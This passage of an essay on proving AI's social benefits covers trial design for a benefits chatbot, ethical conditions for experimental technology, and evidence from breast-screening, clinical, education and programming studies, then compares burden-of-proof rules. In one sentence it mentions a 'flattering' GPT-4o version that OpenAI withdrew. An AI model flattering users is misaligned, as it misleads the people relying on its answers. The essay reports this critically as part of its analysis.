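Chance alone will produce some difference between two groups of applicants, so the agency has to work out how many it needs. The usual formula for the number in each group is

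n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the chatbot and the caseworkers were equally good, the trial would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a five-point difference if there really is one. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 eligible applicants in each group. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many.

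With these numbers, the agency is unlikely to miss a real five-point gain, but it still has to decide how to act on each possible result. With 1,470 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. If the chatbot achieved 64% and the caseworkers 60%, the gain would be statistically significant but below the target. Even a chatbot whose true rate was exactly 65% would measure below 65% about half the time. The agency could decide beforehand to adopt the chatbot if its measured lead is at least five points, reject it if the lead is under 3.5, and collect more data if the lead falls in between. It should also define success as a lead over the caseworkers in the trial, because a busy winter could slow both groups and leave both well below their expected rates.

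Assigning individual applicants at random may not work, since people at the same office share its staff. If the chatbot saves the staff time, they will process everybody's applications faster, including those of people in the caseworker group. The agency can avoid this by randomly assigning whole offices, but then it needs more applicants, because those at one office tend to have similar results. The number rises by a factor of

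1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of applicants per office and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 applicants per office and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. Each group then needs about 4,400 applicants at 44 offices. Studying 1,000 applicants at each office would reduce the number of offices only to 31 per group, so a state with 20 offices can't run this trial alone. It could join with a neighbouring state, or admit that it will be able to detect only a larger gain.

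The safety limit is necessary because the agency could reach its target by refusing people. Suppose 1,000 applicants are eligible and the chatbot gets 600 of them paid on time, a rate of 60%. If it wrongly turns away 80 of the others and the agency records them as ineligible, the rate rises to 600 out of 920, or 65%. To prevent this, reviewers who don't know which group an applicant was in should decide who was eligible. They should also count people who gave up partway through the chatbot conversation.

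Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of eligible applicants. The agency has to show that any increase with the chatbot is smaller than two percentage points. Finding no significant increase isn't enough, since a small trial would rarely detect one. With individual assignment and the same power, the trial needs about 1,510 people per group if the true rates are equal. A limit of one point would require about 6,030 per group, so the agency must decide whether the stricter limit justifies the larger trial.

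If the chatbot fails on either measure, the $2 million goes to caseworkers. Before it signs, the agency should make sure the vendor contract allows this.

### "Improve" is a value judgement

The agency cannot learn from a trial whether faster payment is worth a few more wrongful refusals, or whether applicants would rather wait a week longer and talk to a person. Someone has to choose in order to write the hypothesis down, and others can then see the choice and object to it.

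Researchers often let one organisation define the problem. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, read 99 contributions to four conferences on AI and data science "for good". The large majority took their definition of the problem from a partner such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described an explicit process for involving several groups in the definition. How the problem is defined can matter more than the quality of the software. Berendt notes that people who see drug use as a crime will look for better ways to direct police patrols. One team of researchers instead asked when users were dying, and found that many took fatal overdoses soon after leaving prison. Giving out emergency kits with basic instructions significantly reduced the deaths.

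Critics make factual claims as well as value judgements, and their factual claims need testing too. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Abeba Birhane urged governments to demand sound evidence for AI's promised benefits instead of only documenting its risks. She also said that AI does not solve problems such as hunger or poor access to education, because they require political will. She may well be right that software can't replace political decisions, but whether a particular tool gets more children into school is a factual question, and the answer could vary by country.

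### Basic research has no single use

The author of a mathematical proof about an algorithm has no setting or comparator to name, and she needs evidence of social benefit only if she promises such a benefit. Kou and colleagues think that even theoretical papers contain implicit claims about social benefit, because their funders and readers expect something useful. If so, the funder usually makes the claim, which concerns a whole programme of research. A funder can test that claim across many projects over many years, much as Jones and Summers did for research in general.

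### Society-wide effects have no control group

Some effects spread too widely for a simple trial to measure. Suppose an AI system writes excellent job applications, and a trial finds that people who use it get hired more often. If the number of jobs stays the same, they may have taken jobs from people in the comparison group, and the trial would record a benefit despite no overall gain in employment. Researchers could check for this by offering the system to a different share of job seekers in each of many towns, then counting how many people have jobs, including those who were never offered it. For effects on a whole country's politics or culture, researchers may have only comparisons over time, which are much weaker evidence, so claims that AI improves or harms either one should be modest.

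The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes a different way to learn about effects that nobody can predict. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he argues that introducing a technology that people have little practical experience with is already a social experiment. He recommends introducing it gradually, watching what happens and being ready to change or stop it. He calls this trial-and-error learning and contrasts it with scientific hypothesis testing, so his proposal complements the six steps above.

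### Experiments on people who have not consented

If van de Poel is right, an agency that gives every applicant a new chatbot is experimenting on all of them, and without a comparison group it will learn very little. With a trial, the agency would expose fewer people and learn more. It still couldn't ignore consent, especially when applicants need the money and have nowhere else to apply.

Van de Poel thinks that individual informed consent, the usual rule in medicine, suits technology badly. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and asking each of them would give any one person a veto. The information they would need may also not exist yet. He therefore proposes sixteen conditions, derived from four principles of medical ethics:

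- **Avoiding harm (seven conditions).** Learn what you can by other means first, monitor the effects while protecting privacy, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, scale up slowly, avoid becoming locked in, and don't undermine society's ability to cope with surprises.
- **Doing good (two).** It must be reasonable to expect social benefits, and everyone's responsibilities must be clear.
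- **Respecting autonomy (four).** People know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, and those taking part can influence it and withdraw.
- **Justice (three).** Vulnerable people receive extra protection or particular benefit, or stay out of the experiment. Risks and benefits are fairly shared, and those responsible reverse any harm or compensate for it.

In the chatbot trial, the state legislature could approve the plan, and any applicant could ask for a caseworker at any time. If an applicant did so, the agency would still count them in the chatbot group, because otherwise its results would leave out the people the chatbot served worst. The agency could also compensate anyone it wrongly refused.

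Van de Poel says his conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them. The condition about benefits is the easiest to abuse. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate the balance of benefits and risks for a truly new technology. But an agency that already presumes technology is beneficial will find almost any expectation reasonable. It would be safer to also require a written hypothesis.

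Dekker and colleagues, who include van de Poel, turned the conditions into procedures for AI in education. They propose testing software first as a prototype, then in a field experiment and finally with a representative sample of pupils. They recommend these stages when a teacher remains in control, and would require them when the software takes over tasks without guaranteed supervision. For an AI tutor that teaches children with no teacher overseeing it, they would also require approval from a public committee, which would have to be created first. They haven't yet tried the procedures on real projects, and they acknowledge that researchers may see them as one more requirement.

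## What tests of AI's benefits have found

A small number of trials have tested whether AI systems are useful, with mixed results. AI helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers. Kenyan clinicians wrote better notes with AI, but their patients didn't clearly recover better. Turkish pupils who practised maths with a chatbot did worse than their classmates when they had to work without it. Few of these trials tested more than two or three of the five claims in a typical AI proposal: that the system works, that people use it, that it improves the intended outcome, that it works better than the alternatives, and that it is worth its costs.

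### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

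*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists in a breast-screening trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 under double reading without it, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last screening found nothing. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the final rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

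The researchers set out to show only that AI was not much worse. They decided beforehand that it would pass if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software passed narrowly. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no more false alarms.

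These figures leave some doubt about what women gained. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them may have given women valuable extra time, or some may never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but harmless cancers also tend to be small. Comparing deaths between the groups would be more decisive but would take many more years.

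MASAI is still among the best evidence for any use of AI, because it compared AI with the usual practice of having two trained radiologists read each mammogram. Even if the AI had only matched them, the clinics would have saved a lot of scarce radiologist time. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save, and the same software would have to find more cancers that matter to be worth using.

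### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training rather than a doctor's degree. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, and red for a possible safety problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians did so in only about 60% of visits.

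*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The difference grew after Penda, the clinic operator, began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Every clinician in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave.

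The research team came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians judged the errors. A more serious weakness is that they worked from the written notes. If the software reminds a clinician to write down a question she would have asked anyway, her notes will contain fewer errors, but her patient will get the same care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

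In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how almost the same tool affected patients' health. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

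Those raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the two patient groups came from different mixes of clinics. One large clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one additional failure. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

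The notes improved again when clinicians had AI, with reviewers clearly more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. This agrees with the earlier finding about errors, but patients had no measurable gain within two weeks.

One reason may be that clinicians often didn't act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%. Most patients also recover from common infections whatever the clinician does, so perfect advice could have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

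AI Consult may be worth buying even if it does little for patients' health. Its model fees were about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues treat this saving as no more than a promising sign, because they looked for it only after the trial and the fees leave out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes a study in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This is strong evidence for the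 first claim, that the system can diagnose. But simulated patients can't recover or get worse, and the study had no clinician who might ignore the system's advice. The Kenyan trial had real patients and clinicians who could ignore the advice, and its results were much more modest.

### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI in maths lessons with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and they then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third group had a tutor that ran on the same model but with instructions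 from teachers, which included the correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with books, and pupils with the tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the tutor group scored about the same as the pupils with books, but the chatbot group scored 17% worse. Many pupils had asked the chatbot for the answers. Those who did worse on the exam did not realise they had learned less.

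A company selling either product could have honestly reported a large improvement in practice scores. But scores with the chatbot rose partly because pupils were doing less of the thinking, which made them a misleading measure of learning. The teachers' instructions prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain over a book. The trial couldn't show the effects of a year's use, during which pupils might learn to use the chatbot better or come to rely on it more.

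### Fifty-two studies among 1,686

A trial at one school is thin evidence for a policy, and until recently there was little other evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), a review of research relevant to schools published in March 2026 by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, identified 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect. None measured effects on pupils in American schools. Many studied adults, and some of the studies lasted only 20 minutes. Students generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed after they lost it. Tools with built-in guardrails, such as a tutor that gives hints, looked more promising.

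The AI Hub for Education updated its review of research on AI in K-12 education in November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 1,686 papers in the hub's collection by the end of June 2026, more than twice as many as in the first review. The hub's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reports that the number of causal papers has risen from 20 to 52, about 3% of the collection. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

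The economist David Deming changed his mind somewhat about AI in education as the evidence grew. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they indicated that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and he writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) that they gave him "some cause for optimism". He still distinguishes good uses of AI from bad ones, so a school board can't assume his optimism applies to every product.

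These studies suggest that an AI reading tutor is more likely to help children if it makes them do the reading than if it reads for them. A school district considering one should measure how well the children read without it.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming is one of the most common professional uses of AI, and programmers are enthusiastic about it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saved programmers time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

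Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The finding that AI slowed programmers down is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first study and by 4% for the new recruits, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the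 risk of having to do them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find that it saves her no time, although it actually saves her a quarter of her time overall.

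METR then tried other methods. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with an AI coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The results suggested that the staff finished these tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI. That is roughly an upper limit, since people give AI the tasks that suit it.

In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week gains much less than a week's worth of useful work if she would not otherwise have made the chart. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold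 gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

The most recent evidence is an 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

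METR now thinks that AI probably speeds up programmers and is accelerating research at Anthropic, by amounts that nobody has measured well. It is wrong to cite the 2025 slowdown as a fact about today's AI. The finding that people can misjudge their own gains by about 40 percentage points has held up better, and is a reason to be cautious about user surveys in any field.

### From faster coding to profits

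Even when AI makes programmers faster, their employer may not get much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million pieces of work, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies. The companies adopted AI at different times, so the economists could compare recent adopters with companies that hadn't yet started using it. AI made coding more productive, but the gain did not carry through fully to software output or employment. With AI agents, code review was the obstacle. Colleagues took longer to check each change, asked for revisions more often and wrote more comments.

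Surveys of whole companies show a bigger gap between using AI and profiting from it. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one business function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that only 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, about the same share as before. AI is also less widely used among ordinary businesses than in McKinsey's sample. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use it.

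AI may also have worked in the 63% of companies outside the 37% figure. Competition may have passed the gains on to customers as lower prices, and some firms will have spent heavily on AI and not yet earned the money back. The survey also relies on managers' accounts of what AI did, and most of them can't know what their profits would have been without it. Adoption supports only the second of the five claims, so the survey is mainly useful for answering executives who cite wide adoption as evidence that AI is profitable.

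### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

In the early 2010s, the state of Wisconsin introduced software that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out of high school, so that schools can help them in time. The software is a much simpler kind of AI than a chatbot. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly ten years of data.

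The predictions were accurate, in that pupils with higher risk scores were more likely to drop out. To find out whether the system also helped, the researchers compared pupils just above the cutoff for the high-risk label with pupils just below it. The two groups were almost identical apart from the label, so if the label led schools to give effective help, the labelled pupils should have graduated more often. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

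A risk score can help a pupil only if the school responds to it effectively. Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores at all. Dropping out is so concentrated in particular schools and districts that the state could direct help about as efficiently by choosing the schools with the greatest need. They argue that this would be true even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective ways to help. The study is unusual in comparing an AI system with a low-tech alternative, though it relied on existing data rather than a trial of both methods.

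### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions, which accounts for part of the difference in their results:

| Study | Comparator | Outcome | Time span | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists without AI | Cancers found at and between screenings | About two years | Works; outcome; beats current practice |
| Kenyan randomised trial | The same record system without AI | Failed treatments | 14 days | Use; outcome; costs, in part |
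| Microsoft | Physicians with reference materials | Correct diagnoses of simulated cases | One case | Works |
| Turkish maths trial | Books and notes | Exam scores without AI | Four sessions | Outcome |
| METR's 2025 trial | The same programmers without AI | Time per task | About two hours per task | Outcome |
| Wisconsin | Similar pupils without the label | Graduation | Several years | Works; outcome; alternatives, in part |

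AI generally looked best when researchers measured its most immediate effects. It improved clinicians' notes more clearly than patients' recovery, practice scores more than exam scores, and code more than finished software. Other factors also affect the later outcomes, such as clinicians ignoring the AI's advice or colleagues having to check its code. Fewer such factors affect breast screening, because its main purpose is to find cancers and hospitals already know how to treat the ones it finds.

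A tool's design also mattered. The two Turkish products used the same model, but the one without built-in instructions from teachers harmed pupils' exam results, while the one with them left results unchanged. At Penda, clinicians often didn't ask for advice when they had to press a button to get it, so the second version gave it automatically. A trial of "AI in schools" or "AI in clinics" therefore tests one product, and a district that buys a different product built on the same model may get a different result.

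None of these trials compared AI with spending the same money on something else. Penda's history suggests that this comparison could matter a lot. In 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda added simple decision trees to its medical records to remind clinicians how to treat common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, alongside other efforts to improve quality, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Those reminders may have left the AI with less to improve. A clinic that has neither might reasonably start with the reminders, which are inexpensive and don't need a language model.

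### How quickly a result goes out of date

The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then the model used in the trial was old, and Agweyu and colleagues advise readers to treat the result as a benchmark for its time. The final MASAI results came out more than three years after the last woman in that trial was screened.

Newer versions of a model don't improve everything equally. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program, including the one used in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. These figures give no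 evidence that the upgrade would reduce interval cancers. Checking a new version on old cases is therefore worthwhile, and it takes far less time than another trial of 100,000 women.

Findings about how people and institutions respond to a model usually stay true for longer than findings about what it can do, which may be out of date within months. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong. Current models would get nearly all of them right, but that wouldn't make pupils do the work themselves, and might give them more reason to copy. In Wisconsin, schools would still need staff to help the pupils even if the predictions were perfect. Most of Penda's red alerts were already sound, so better advice would change little unless clinicians acted on more of it.

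Institutions can also change, sometimes because of AI. Companies may let AI do more of the code review that Chen and Stratton identified as a bottleneck. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic has some of the world's best models and a strong reason to reorganise around them, so a hospital or school district will probably adapt more slowly.

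### Which uses get tested

The published trials are not a fair sample of how people use AI. To run a trial, researchers need an organisation that will let them in, keep good records and give the system to some people but not others. Sweden's screening programme and Penda's clinics could do this. Pupils who ask a chatbot for help at home are much harder to study, because few families would agree to go without it for a year. METR had the same difficulty with programmers, and the problem will become more common as people come to depend on AI.

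This can bias the results in either direction. Organisations that volunteer are often well run and keen for the technology to succeed, so they may get better results than others would. But Penda's high standards may have left less room for improvement, as Agweyu and colleagues point out, so the same tool might do more good in a struggling clinic. METR's second experiment probably missed the people and tasks that gained most. Companies also run many experiments they never publish, and they have more reason to announce successes.

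Summaries of the research can make the bias worse. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Combining weak studies doesn't make them strong, and papers on the same subject often draw on the same studies, so the 39 papers are weaker support than they may seem. A school board that reads one of these summaries should check whether a few of the underlying studies measured learning after the pupils had stopped using the AI.

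## Who should bear the burden of proof, and when testing is worth the wait

A burden of proof determines who has to supply evidence, and what happens if nobody does. Suppose a company has built an AI reading tutor and nobody knows how it affects children. Under permission by default, schools may use the tutor until somebody shows that it does serious harm. Under strict precaution, they have to wait until the company shows that it is harmless. Under proof of benefit, they have to wait until the company shows that it improves children's reading.

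Precaution and proof of benefit can both delay a launch, but they stop different products. An AI tutor that teaches nothing and hurts nobody would pass a test of harmlessness but fail a test of benefit. Chemotherapy would fail the first test and pass the second, because the drugs are poisonous but can do a cancer patient more good than harm.

### Three rules and their typical errors

The policy researcher Adam Thierer is the best-known defender of permission by default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that they can deal with other problems as they arise. His best argument is that people often make a technology safe by using it. He told Reason, in *Beyond Permissionless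 Innovation*, that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were very dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error.

When this rule errs, it typically lets a harm continue while somebody gathers the proof. *Permissionless Innovation or Precautionary Principle* (2016), a commentary on the regulation of 3D printing, raises this objection. American garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the government did not start to phase it out until the 1970s. The people breathing the lead could not run the studies themselves, and the companies selling it had little reason to.

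The case for precaution is strongest where damage would be severe and permanent, because trial and error doesn't work if the first error can't be undone. Thierer defines precaution as banning innovations until their developers prove they will cause no harm, a test hardly any product could pass. But Thierer opposes precaution, and the best-known official version is much milder. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require anyone to prove a product harmless. Thierer later conceded, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), that precaution is often less rigid than its critics suggest, and that neither its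 supporters nor his own side has a widely shared definition of technological harm. A school board would have the same trouble deciding whether a reading teacher's lost job counts as a harm caused by the tutor.

Precaution typically goes wrong by protecting whatever people already use, however dangerous. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. A government that kept self-driving cars off those roads until they caused no deaths would be choosing human drivers without comparing the two. The reversal test can expose this kind of bias.

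Since 1962, the United States has required companies to show, with well-controlled studies, that a new drug has the benefits claimed on its label. Before that, they had to show only that it was safe. The best argument for the change is that when regulators reviewed about 3,400 drug products approved between 1938 and 1962, they judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed these for years and people had willingly bought them, so neither professional judgement nor the market had removed them from use.

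This rule tends to keep out or delay good products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. The number also fell in Britain during the 1960s, before Britain had a similar law, so the American law can't account for the whole drop. But trials are expensive, and some useful drugs will never earn enough to pay for one. Even Thierer seems to treat medicines as a special case. When Jared Meyer asked him to explain permissionless innovation, Thierer gave a new drug as an example of something that might cause serious harm.

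### The Collingridge dilemma

All three rules face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University in England, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. By the time people can see a technology's effects, they have organised their work around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

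A school district could cancel an AI reading tutor in its first month with one email. After five years, it may have stopped hiring reading specialists and built its timetable around the software. It would also have to wait that long to learn how well the first seven-year-olds to use the tutor read at twelve. This delay is a problem for permission by default, which relies on correcting mistakes late, when that is expensive. It is also a problem for precaution and proof of benefit, because both rely on knowing the effects early, before there is much evidence of them.

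Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to reverse and introducing them in small steps, so that people can learn quickly from each one. Van de Poel's conditions for social experiments are much the same. A company can withdraw an AI model much faster than a city can remove a motorway, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. But the jobs, contracts and habits that people build around a model are harder to undo.

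The dilemma is also less severe when researchers can measure an important effect early. The Swedish mammography trial took years, but it gave clinics evidence about missed cancers before most of them had reorganised around AI. For such effects, an organisation can choose whether to test before launching.

### A calculation: launch now or test first

Whether to test first depends largely on how likely people are to correct a mistake after launch. In an invented example, an agency is considering an AI system that it would use for ten years. The system has a 60% chance of yielding $10 million a year and a 40% chance of losing $12 million a year. A test would show which, but it would cost $2 million and delay the launch by a year, leaving nine years of use. The amounts below are in millions of dollars over the ten years, without discounting later years.

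| Decision | If the system is beneficial (60%) | If it is harmful (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch with no way back | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Test, then launch only if beneficial | +88 | −2 | 52 |
| Launch, and withdraw after a year if harmful | +100 | −12 | 55.2 |

An irreversible launch is better on average than doing nothing, so an agency that asked only whether the odds were favourable would go ahead. It would give up an average of $40 million by not testing first.

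Launching the system and reliably withdrawing it if it proves harmful is slightly better even than testing first. Launching first risks a year of harm, at an average cost of $4.8 million (a 40% chance of losing $12 million). Testing first costs $8 million on average, made up of $2 million for the test and $6 million in benefits lost to the delay (a 60% chance of losing $10 million). Delay has a cost, as Andreessen and Amodei argue, and here it is larger than the cost of the test.

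But this depends on the agency actually withdrawing the system. If it withdraws a harmful system after a year with probability q, and otherwise keeps it for all ten, launching first is worth

60 − 0.4 × [12q + 120(1 − q)] = 12 + 43.2q

This is more than 52 only if q is above 40 ÷ 43.2, or about 93%, so an agency with a 90% chance of withdrawing a harmful system should still test first.

The speed of withdrawal also matters. If withdrawal is certain but takes t years, launching first is worth 60 − 4.8t million dollars, which is more than $52 million only if the delay is under about 20 months. Ending the use of the Arkansas home-care algorithm took three years, and with a delay that long, launching first would be worth $45.6 million.

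Nobody knows how often organisations withdraw harmful AI systems, or how fast. The campaigns Johnson and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate q, because each began only after somebody had noticed a harm. An agency that claims to be above 93% should at least be able to name systems it has withdrawn and say how long each withdrawal took.

The example also shows when the presumption of benefit is reasonable. If the system had more than about a 91% chance of being beneficial, launching it with no way back would be worth more than testing it. A district may be in that position if similar schools have had good results with the same software. But even a system with a 5% chance of being beneficial would be worth testing, since the test would return an average of $2.5 million after its cost. Refusing to consider such a system would be a mistake, at least if the test hurts nobody.

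### What the calculation leaves out

The averages do not show who loses. If the system pays benefits, the agency may collect most of the $10 million a year in saved wages, while the $12 million loss falls on a few thousand people the system wrongly refuses. A gamble with a good average can still be unfair to people who did not agree to it and gain nothing from it. This unfairness is a reason to test first even when launching first has the higher average, or to compensate anyone the system harms.

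Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the test rejects 10% of beneficial systems and passes 10% of harmful ones, which the agency then keeps. Testing first is then worth about $42.3 million instead of $52 million, and launching first is better if q is above about 70%. A slow test also makes launching first more attractive, particularly for AI, because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

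The calculation's most serious omission is that a year of use may not show the agency whether the system is harmful, because it may have nothing to compare the results with. If refusals rise in the year after every office starts using the software, the cause could be the software, a recession or a change in the rules. Users may not notice a problem either, as with the Turkish pupils and the programmers in METR's first trial. If nobody can tell that the system is harmful, q is close to zero and launching first is worth little more than $12 million.

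A staged launch avoids much of this. The agency could introduce the system in a random half of its offices and compare them with the rest for a year. If the staged launch cost $2 million, the same as the original test, its average value would be $52.6 million, only slightly more than testing first. But the agency would learn while using the system, and if the system is beneficial, half the public would get it a year sooner.

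The losses in the table have an upper limit of $120 million, but some losses have no such limit. If a system could cause an irreversible disaster, a promise to withdraw it afterwards gives no protection, and precaution is the better rule. Permission by default suits a writing assistant that adults choose and can stop using if it disappoints them. Requiring proof of benefit is most useful where people can't refuse a system and its failures are hard to see. Schools and benefits offices often buy such systems.

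### What US agencies must show

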